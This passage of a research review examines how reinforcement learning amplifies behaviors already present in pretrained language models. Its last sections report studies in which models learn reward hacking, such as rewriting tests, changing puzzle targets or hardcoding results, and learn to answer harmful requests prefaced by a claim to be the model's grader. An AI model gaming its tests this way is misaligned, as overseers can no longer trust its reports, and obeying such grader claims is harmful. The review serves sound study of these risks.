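Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on public mathematical data. Most of the mixtures contained general mathematical text and up to three collections of worked problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, in different formats, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose. The researchers could therefore tell from an answer's format which collection it resembled. They then trained the models with outcome reward on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems. Most runs used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

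The models consistently converged on one format. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections was writing almost only TinyGSM-style answers by the end of its first pass through the training problems. Most of its gain in accuracy came in the same period, though pass@64 fell slightly by the end. Training with a KL penalty ten times larger preserved some prose answers, kept pass@64 stable and reached about the same pass@1, so the model didn't have to lose the other formats to become more accurate.

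Reinforcement learning sometimes made a less common format dominant. One base model, pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. After reinforcement learning, the TinyGSM format was dominant, with an amplification factor of about 3.6. TinyGSM answers were usually the most accurate at this model size, so the result fits the growth equations of Rad and colleagues, in which behaviors that pass more often become more common. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports the same tendency in Qwen models, where the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates became more common after training.

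But accuracy did not always decide which format won either. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four, the base model started with similar shares of the two formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning. Perhaps the extra copies made the format easier to reinforce in a way that isn't reflected in the percentages.

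The winning format also depended on model size. When a 1-billion-parameter model learned from all three collections, prose won, although it was the rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at solving problems in prose. If so, the outcome depended on how accurate each format could become with training, which samples from the base model don't show.

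Pretraining also affected how much the models gained on harder problems. After training on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter models that had seen OpenMathInstruct2 improved by about 10 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark, while those that had not improved by 4 or 5. OpenMathInstruct2 contains synthetic problems similar to those in MATH-500, so we would expect this difference if reinforcement learning builds on what models learned in pretraining. However, a format with a 28% share is not rare, so the experiments mostly show how common behaviors compete and provide less evidence about whether reinforcement learning can amplify a very rare one.

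### Four reasoning habits

The formats in *Echo Chamber* are ways of writing a solution. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied habits that help a model find one. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number puzzle that Yuan and colleagues also used. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

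The researchers used another language model to count four habits in the answers:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into smaller steps;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before training, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama. Llama showed little sign of them during training either. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that the habits caused the difference in results.

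To test this, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a step they call priming. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Its accuracy stayed at about 30–35% after priming with empty reasoning or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, so learning to write longer answers does not alone explain the improvement.

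Priming worked just as well when every example reached a wrong answer, as long as the examples showed the habits. This is some of the best evidence for amplification, because the examples can't have helped by supplying correct solutions. Instead, they made the habits more common, and reward could then reinforce those habits when they led to success.

During reinforcement learning, a model primed with four habits came to use backtracking and verification more often, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less often. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted in a model primed with only that habit and backtracking. What happened to a habit therefore depended partly on which others the model had learned.

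Priming used the same puzzle as the later training, so the researchers also tried a broader intervention, closer to pretraining. From OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, they made two sets of documents with 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and one with very few. They had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format. They then continued Llama's pretraining on each set separately and applied reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen after training on the rich set but improved little after training on the other. Because the sets had the same format and size, the habits probably explain the difference.

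Gandhi and colleagues show that adding the habits was enough to help Llama on one puzzle, which is weaker than their claim that the habits are necessary for this kind of improvement. Unprimed Llama had only four attempts per prompt over 250 steps, and it might have discovered the habits in a longer run. The measurements also depend on the model writing out its checks. Late in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one calculation after another until it found the answer, so a count of explicit checks could fall while the model was still searching.

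### Gains from random reward

If pretraining largely determines what reinforcement learning amplifies, some behaviors might grow even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often had no effect on Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

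Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python in its solution but can't run it. Uninformative rewards increased the share of answers with code reasoning from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code reasoning were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest.

Those figures can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with code and for answers without it, increasing code use from 65% to 90% of answers would have added only about 8 points, and using code in every answer would have added less than 12. Training must also have improved the answers in other ways, unless code was especially helpful on the problems where the model had not been using it.

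Random rewards should have no consistent effect, because they are as likely to raise an attempt's probability as to lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect to clipping, GRPO's rule that an update gains nothing from changing a token's probability beyond a set limit. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 90% reaches the lower limit at 72%, where clipping stops further decreases. Its upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops its increases. Common tokens can therefore become more likely even under random rewards. A token with a probability of 1% lacks this advantage because it can reach both limits, at 0.8% and 1.2%.

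This form of amplification doesn't depend on success, so a behavior can become more common during training even if the reward didn't favor it. *Spurious Rewards* recommends repeating the run with random rewards as a control.

Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, without providing a useful learning signal. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random reward largely disappeared on AIME 2025. The review leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts,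 models and clipping settings.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for shortcuts to memorized answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterward, but this would also include any question the model learned to solve during training.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the memorization explanation on problems the models had probably not seen. These included the Operation problems from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to rely little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could complete any of these problems word for word from a partial prompt.

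| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | After correct reward | After random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic (logic puzzles) | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

Random reward helped both models on Operation, so memorized test problems can't be the only explanation. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that such gains require a model already suited to the task, as measured by pass@k. One exception is SynLogic, where random reward raised Qwen's score by 8.7 points even though they class the task as a poor match for the model. Another is KOR-Bench's set of Counterfactual problems, which they class as a good match but where rewarding incorrect answers lowered Qwen's score from 17.2%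 to 12.8%.

Correct reward worked much more widely, and it produced large gains on SynLogic even though both models initially had almost no success on it. Pretraining therefore seems to affect what an uninformative reward amplifies more than what a model can learn from an accurate one. But when Wu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single logic puzzle that it initially solved in 1 of 16 attempts, it improved quickly on that puzzle and others of the same type, but not on different types. This looks more like amplifying a specific method than improving at logic in general.

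### Stories about good and bad AI

Pretraining may also influence how a model behaves toward people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as news articles and science fiction. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

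The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant could choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the assistant could make its successor loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
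|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good conduct had a much larger effect than examples of bad conduct, and their effect extended to situations the documents did not cover. This fits the persona selection model, since the documents could have changed what sort of character the base model associates with an AI assistant.

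Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on good conduct. Most of the original 36-point gap between them remained, at 25 points.

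The model pretrained on bad conduct, however, became less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may help post-training target it. A higher rate of a behavior in the base model can thus lead to a lower rate in the finished model if later training discourages it.

These results show that pretraining can have a lasting effect on a disposition, but they don't test amplification directly because the post-training used no outcome reward. A rate of 45% on two-option questions is also close to chance, so the misaligned choice was not a rare behavior.

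### Amplification or better routing

A rewarded behavior may become more common even if training hasn't strengthened it on every problem. *Select and Improve* shows how this can happen when a model learns which strategy to use on which problem.

The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an unfamiliar form of arithmetic with scrambled symbols. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, which suits forward reasoning, where the model applies the operations in order. Others gave the result and asked for the starting value, which suits backward reasoning, where the model undoes the operations from the end. One version of the model learned only forward reasoning, another learned only backward reasoning, and a third learned both but used one or the other at random. The researchers then trained all three with GRPO on longer problems.

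| Strategies learned | Finding the result, before | Finding the result, after | Finding the start, before | Finding the start, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Within about 40 steps, the model that could use both strategies had learned to pick the one that suited each problem. This accounts for most of its improvement. The model that could only reason backward had no other strategy to pick, so its gain from 38.9% to 96.0% must have come from carrying out that strategy more accurately.

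*Select and Improve* then changed the mix of training problems. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems asked for a result, the model ended up using forward reasoning in about the same percentage of its answers. In the 90% case, forward reasoning rose from about half of all answers to 90%. The paper concludes that this apparent amplification was a result of strategy selection. The model also solved nearly all the problems that asked for a starting value, so it had presumably almost stopped using forward reasoning on those.

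This conclusion challenges the amplification view less if the base rate is taken separately for each kind of prompt. The success rates of the single-strategy models roughly indicate what conditioning on success would predict. Starting from an even split, forward reasoning would rise to about 89% on problems that ask for a result (97.1 / (97.1 + 11.9)), and backward reasoning to about 78% on problems that ask for a starting value. Further training could take both close to 100%. So amplification on each kind of prompt can produce the routing.

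The results do contradict a simpler version of the amplification view, in which reward makes a successful strategy more common on every problem. On an equal mix of the two kinds of problem, forward reasoning succeeds about 54% of the time and backward reasoning about 25%. If training had strengthened the strategy with the better average, the model would have come to use forward reasoning on both kinds, and it would have failed most problems that ask for a starting value.

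Researchers can distinguish general amplification from routing by measuring how often the model uses a strategy on each kind of problem before and after training. General amplification should increase the strategy's use on every kind, while routing should increase it on some and reduce it on others. Researchers can also take a model trained on the 90% mix and test it on equal numbers of both kinds. The model should then use forward reasoning about half the time under routing, but almost always under general amplification.

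*Echo Chamber* reports the share of each format across all its test problems, so its results can't fully separate these explanations. But in the run with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the less accurate format took over almost completely, which is hard to explain if the model was learning to use the best strategy for each problem. Similarly, a coding model that special-cases tests in 60% of all attempts might do so in 60% of its attempts at every task, or in every attempt at 60% of the tasks. Counting the hacks separately for each task would show which.

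## How rare a behavior can be and still be learned

The formats that became dominant in *Echo Chamber* were already common before reinforcement learning began. Rare behaviors are harder to learn, because training can reinforce a behavior only after the model has produced it and received a reward. The growth equations suggest that rarity slows learning but does not prevent it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested this in an artificial world where they could vary the frequency of one behavior a thousandfold.

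### The key and the hammer

In the text game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and two tools lie beside it, for example a key and a hammer. The key is the usual tool and opens the chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and only the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player can't tell a jammed key from a changed lock. The tests use nine such rules, each linking an obstacle to its usual tool.

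If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this lock is one of them after the key has failed k times is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2ᵏ),

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%. A good player therefore tries the key twice and then switches.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched with this probability. The models copied the player closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning reduced switching to 10% after one failure, when it didn't help, and increased it to 77% after two, when it did. This resembles the routing in *Select and Improve*, and it happened even though the key had won most of the rewarded games.

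To make switching rare, the researchers had a second scripted player play most of the games. This player kept using the key until it had failed four times, when switching was too late to help. Depending on the mixture, between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions in the training data were switches after two failures. The researchers trained ten models at each of seven levels of rarity, then ran GRPO on each model three times, with group sizes of 4, 16 and 64. Each run used 102,400 attempts.

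### All nine rules or none

Of the 210 runs, 138 learned the switch on none of the nine rules, 53 learned it on all nine, and 19 learned it on some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that a run takes off if it learns the switch on more than half of the rules. At the highest starting frequency, 21 of 30 runs took off. At starting frequencies of 1 in 232 decisions or rarer, none of the 90 runs did, and training reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The models kept earning rewards with the key, so the hammer became rarer before it had succeeded often enough to spread.

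In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching to it for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers think training reinforced a general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails, because this had succeeded on other rules. They did not look inside the network to confirm this.

The theorems of Wu and colleagues do not account for this kind of carry-over from one output to another. Anyone forecasting from base rates therefore has to guess how broadly the network will generalize, and defining a learnable behavior too narrowly can make it look impossible to learn.

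### Counting successful groups

Near the boundary, the same base model might take off with one group size and not with another. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a single number, computed before training, predicted the odds. A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. Let qᵢ be the chance that one attempt at problem i does this, N the group size and r the number of times each problem appears. The expected number of successful groups is then

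D = Σ r · (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ).

They fitted the following curve to 400 runs:

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ D)).

The chance of take-off is about 10% with 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and about 90% with 80.

Counting successful attempts works less well. Runs with groups of 256 found the hammer about as often as runs with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 took off, compared with 9 of 10. The large groups often contained several successful attempts, and the model learns little more from a second success in the same group. Counting distinct problems also fails, since showing the model the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that took off from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10.

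They then tried four and eight times the original training budget on the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, which no run had learned before. This time 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the curve predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve predicts that a run would have a 50% chance of learning it at about 40 times the original budget, but the researchers did not test this.

Early successes also make later ones more likely. With the number of groups held fixed, 6 of 10 runs took off when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times. The count uses the base model's rates throughout, so it underestimates the effect of repetition. Restarting from the base model discards this progress and makes take-off less likely. With an undivided budget,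 9 of 10 runs took off. When the same budget was split into two, four or eight fresh starts, at least one start took off in 7, 5 and 3 of 10 cases, respectively.

The count remained the best predictor under twelve changes to the training recipe, but the threshold changed. A lower learning rate required two to three times as many successful groups. Dividing the advantages by their spread required about one and a half times as many, even though under the growth equations this division should speed up the learning of rare behaviors. The optimizer in most of these runs already rescales each update according to the size of recent ones, which may cancel much of the predicted speedup.

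### What 1 in 10,000 would cost

Suppose a behavior appears in 1 of every 10,000 attempts on average and always earns the reward, while everything else fails. A group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%. To expect 35 groups with a success, a developer would need about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts.

At this rate, group size hardly affects the number of attempts needed, because two successes almost never fall in the same group. Group size matters more when the behavior is more common. At a base rate of 1%, producing 35 successful groups would take about 3,600 attempts with groups of 4 and about 9,700 with groups of 256.

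Learning a behavior takes many more attempts than finding it once. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026), a study of how to prepare models for reinforcement learning, notes that the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 10,000 here. Based on the toy world, learning the behavior would take 35 times as many, or 350,000. A real training run can still include that many attempts, since the one by Cheng and colleagues drew about 1.6 million answers.

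A brief test can't distinguish a rare behavior from an impossible one. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to decide in advance to stop a run if its first steps produce no rewards and no groups with mixed results. But with 512 attempts per step, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would not appear in the first five steps about 77% of the time. Stopping may still be sensible, because 350,000 attempts would take about 680 such steps.

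*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a solution the model would usually find within 256 attempts can still be missing from all eight of its training attempts.

The figure of 35 comes from the key-and-hammer world, where the models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and the only behavior studied was switching tools. The fitted curve also failed to predict the threshold for recipes outside the range used to fit it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, but it gave too many invalid commands to be trained. Nobody yet knows the threshold for a coding model learning to special-case tests, or whether such a model would show the same all-or-nothing pattern.

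### Changing the base rate before training

Clay and colleagues varied the base rate of a behavior in ordinary language models. The behavior was producing the film quotation mentioned earlier, word for word. They fine-tuned one version of each model on data in which a fifth of the examples were the quotation, to make it more likely, and trained another version to make it less likely. They then gave all versions the same reinforcement learning, with a reward for the full quotation. The table shows how often the models produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

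| Model | After training against the quotation | Unaltered | After training on the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% → 0% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

Because the researchers changed the base rate within each model, differences between models can't explain the pattern. Qwen3-8B never learned the quotation on its own but learned it perfectly after fine-tuning made it common. However, they drew 10,000 samples for each measurement, so when the measured rate is 0%, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%.

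In Clay and colleagues' table, the unaltered Qwen3-1.7B's rate rises about twentyfold, to 10%, although they describe the model as a complete failure. Growth from a low rate is slow at first and then sudden, so the run may have ended too early. The results show that these base rates were too low for this amount of training, but not that there is a fixed threshold below which a behavior can't be learned.

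Partial credit can make rare behaviors easier to learn. When the researchers rewarded answers according to how closely they matched the quotation, the unaltered Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%. When another language model also gave credit for five intermediate steps, the success rate reached 92.2%, and some of the solutions combined the steps differently from the solution the researchers had used for fine-tuning.

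Clay and colleagues conclude that an informative enough reward can teach behaviors that the base model almost never shows. But their best example started at 3.9%, which is not especially rare, and the unaltered Qwen3-8B learned nothing even with partial credit for the quotation. The five steps also came from people who knew how to solve that problem, so the reward supplied some of the knowledge the model lacked.

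Partial credit can raise a model's reward without leading it to the correct answer. The model trained against the correct answer, 117, reached an average reward of about 0.6 but never gave that answer. A response with a wrong answer can earn at most 0.6, either by completing all five steps or by giving 118, which comes from counting one solution twice. The model had apparently relearned nearly everything except the final answer that the earlier training had suppressed.

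### Theorems about the cost of exploration

The experiments leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the price of rarity. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that in general it can't. They consider any learner that can obtain answers only by sampling them from the model, either with its original weights or with others. They count separately how many answers it samples and how many it submits for a reward. Their measure of rarity is

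C = max over y of π*(y) / π₀(y),

where π₀ is the base model and π* is the best trade between reward and distance from it. C is thus the largest amplification factor that the optimum requires for any single output. In the earlier example, where a tilt with β = 0.1 raised a behavior from 1 in 10,000 to 69%, C is about 6,900.

Foster and colleagues show that in the worst case the learner must sample about C answers, up to a ceiling that depends on the penalty and on how many directions the model can change in. To prove this, they construct a problem with one hidden good answer, which the learner can find in only three ways. It can sample the base model until the answer turns up. It can search blindly for weights that make the answer likely, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of directions. Or it can request rewards for a substantial share of all possible answers.

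But a learner doesn't need a reward for every answer it samples. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that first draws many answers from the base model and then requests rewards only for pairs of answers that differ in ways its data doesn't yet cover. The number of rewards stays manageable even when good answers are very rare, although the number of samples still grows with C. Rarer good answers therefore require more computation but not more feedback, which matters if each reward requires a laboratory test or a person's judgment. With GRPO, they require more of both, because it scores every attempt.

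The number of attempts needed can also fall if the learner explores one step at a time. Suppose an answer requires ten particular steps, each with a 10% chance. The base model would produce the whole answer once in 10 billion attempts. A learner that could return to a partial answer and recognize a good next step would need only about ten tries for each step, or a hundred in all. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind under extra assumptions about how the value of a partial answer depends on its features. Clay and colleagues' partial credit could help so much for the same reason.

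These proofs cover a simplified model that learns only how to weigh a fixed set of internal features. The hidden answer is also a worst case because no easier success leads toward it. In the key-and-hammer world, by contrast, success on one rule helped with the others. So the theorem does not imply that all behaviors with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 are equally hard to learn.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how pretraining determines this price. If π is a distribution of good answers, they define

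Cov_N = the probability, over answers y from π, that π(y) / π₀(y) ≥ N.

This is the share of the good distribution's answers that the base model produces at least N times less often than that distribution does, so a lower value is better. The paper proves that best-of-n sampling with a number of attempts proportional to N falls short of the good distribution's success rate by roughly this share. For GRPO and similar methods, it says only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

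The average error that pretraining minimizes can hide such gaps. Suppose one model makes good answers 2 times too rare on 90% of problems and 1,000 times too rare on the rest, while another makes them 3.7 times too rare on every problem. Measured by the logarithm of these ratios, both have the same average error. But with 100 attempts per problem, the first would fail on most of the difficult 10%, while the second would fail on few problems. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that coverage sometimes got worse during training while the average error kept improving. The version of a model saved when it predicts text best is therefore not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

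Their main theorem is more encouraging: learning to predict the next token improves coverage faster than it improves the average error. They illustrate this with a model that has to learn how often a rare event occurs, where the true probability is p. Given several times 1/p examples, the model will almost certainly estimate the probability as at least p/2. With fewer examples, the event may never appear, and the model may give it a probability of zero. This makes the average error infinite but worsens coverage by only p. Good coverage is therefore reassuring about overall performance, but it still allows a model to miss the rarest behaviors, which matters to someone who cares about one of them.

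### A little help from a teacher

The lower bound of Foster and colleagues applies only to a learner that gets all its answers from the model, so a developer can avoid it by supplying solutions from elsewhere. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for a small number of problems near the limit of what a model can solve.

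They first sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to sort the problems by difficulty. They then select 20 to 43 problems that the model solves very rarely or never, have a stronger model write solutions, and fine-tune the weaker model on them. Finally, they run GRPO on problems that are hard but that the model sometimes solves. They repeat the procedure three times, measuring difficulty again each time.

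A small improvement in a tiny success rate can make the next stage practical. If fine-tuning raised a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the 35 successful groups from the earlier calculation would take about 18,000 attempts instead of 350,000. Qu's experiments with a few hundred combined examples worked similarly.

Cai and colleagues tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts, counting each model separately. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before, a difference far too large to be explained by sampling luck.

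The results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the gain. Yue and colleagues found that distillation alone can expand coverage, and Cai and colleagues report no comparison with models that received only the teacher's solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning also outperformed their method on two of the three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. Some of the improvement may come from learning to present answers properly, since Qwen2.5-7B started at only 17.7% on MATH500, compared with 40.8% in tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues.

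## Whether reward hacking and sycophancy are amplified in the same way

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, puzzles and other tasks where developers reward the behavior they want. Misbehavior might be amplified differently. Developers try to train reward hacks out of a model, so hacks may be very rare when reinforcement learning begins. A single hack, such as rewriting the tests, can also earn the reward on thousands of unrelated problems, which no honest solution can do.

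### A hack that most models did not find

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a small coding task. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another file with the test. It returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. The reward depends on passing the test and on correct formatting. The researchers also check each answer against the original puzzle, so they can count the hacks exactly.

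They trained eight instruction-tuned models with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. After this fine-tuning the models still almost never hacked, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to hack in 80–90% of attempts, and in over 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking.

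This is strong evidence for amplification. A model that hacked in 1.2% of attempts would produce at least one hack in about 9% of its groups of eight, giving GRPO many hacks to reinforce. But Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples and never learned to hack, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues describe the starting rates only as nearly zero, so Llama-3.1-8B may have produced fewer hacks than the others or learned less from the hacks it produced.

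They also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking in about 80% of attempts whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though the rise came later with a smaller share. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% of attempts with the 5% share and at roughly half with the larger shares.

The fine-tuning examples also influenced which hack each model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was given no such examples, changed the target instead. In one attempt it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, got 175 instead, and changed the target to 175.

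Hacking then spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among answers that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI judge classed as hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Most of the hacks hardcoded results for the visible tests, which the Countdown training had not rewarded. If training amplified an existing tendency, it must have been broader than rewriting tests, such as a tendency to satisfy the test in whatever way is easiest. The prompts may have encouraged this, because in both tasks they told the model it would be rewarded only if the tests passed and asked it to return the test file.

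### Rewarding hacks in a model trained not to hack

*It's Just a Small Weapon* first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution whose rules forbade gaming an evaluation or helping anyone cause serious harm. In one version, the model had to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and in another because they served American interests.

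The researchers then ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning, with 320 attempts per step, on coding tasks where hacks could earn the reward. For comparison, they trained the constitution models on ordinary bug fixing, where the grader restored the original tests before scoring. They measured hacking on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so only a hack can pass.

| Model | Hack rate before | After ordinary coding training | After hackable coding training |
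|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 3% | Not trained | 38% |
| Rules assigned by the constitution | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Rules grounded in American interests | Below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |

The comparison with ordinary coding training suggests that the opportunity to earn reward by hacking caused most of the growth. The researchers found no difference between the two constitutions beyond the variation between repeated runs, so the gap between 52% and 13% is only weak evidence that the constitutions had different effects.

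A separate experiment in the same study shows the effect of the starting rate more clearly. The researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Before this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the disguised test requests, and the constitution models to at most 1.4%. After 60 steps, the rates were 82% and about 60%. After 120 steps, the original model reached 92% and the constitution models 85–91%, depending on the model and its stage of training. A lower starting rate delayed the behavior but had little effect on its final rate, as the growth equations predict.

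The rule against causing harm doesn't seem to explain the delay. A model whose constitution omitted that rule also started below 1% and had reached only 59% after 60 steps.

### Estimating misbehavior that hardly ever appears

On these figures, hacking became about 13 times as common in the original gpt-oss-20b and about 100 times as common in the model whose constitution assigned the rules. The second estimate is very uncertain, because that model's starting rate of 0.5% corresponds to a single hack in about 204 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the starting rate runs from 0.01% to 2.7%, so the amplification could be anything from about 20-fold to more than 4,000-fold.

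*It's Just a Small Weapon* reports another experiment, where the researchers began each harmful request with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to none of the 313 test requests. After 150 steps of training that rewarded such answers, it gave them to 96%.

Finding no cases in 313 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so this behavior may not be new, even though it looks new. Each training step included 256 attempts at harmful requests with the grader paragraph, so a behavior that occurred in 1 in 1,000 attempts would have appeared about once every four steps. The reward also gave partial credit for partial answers and encouraged full answers to borderline requests, so the model could have moved toward harmful answers before producing a complete one.

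Estimating the rate of a very rare misbehavior to within about 20% by sampling requires roughly 100 occurrences, or a million attempts if the rate is 1 in 10,000. A developer who has an example of a hack can instead calculate the probability of that exact text, without sampling, by multiplying the model's token probabilities. This gives only a lower limit on the rate of the behavior, because the model could write the same hack in many other ways. For example, if each of 200 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of less than one in a billion, even if the hack itself is common.

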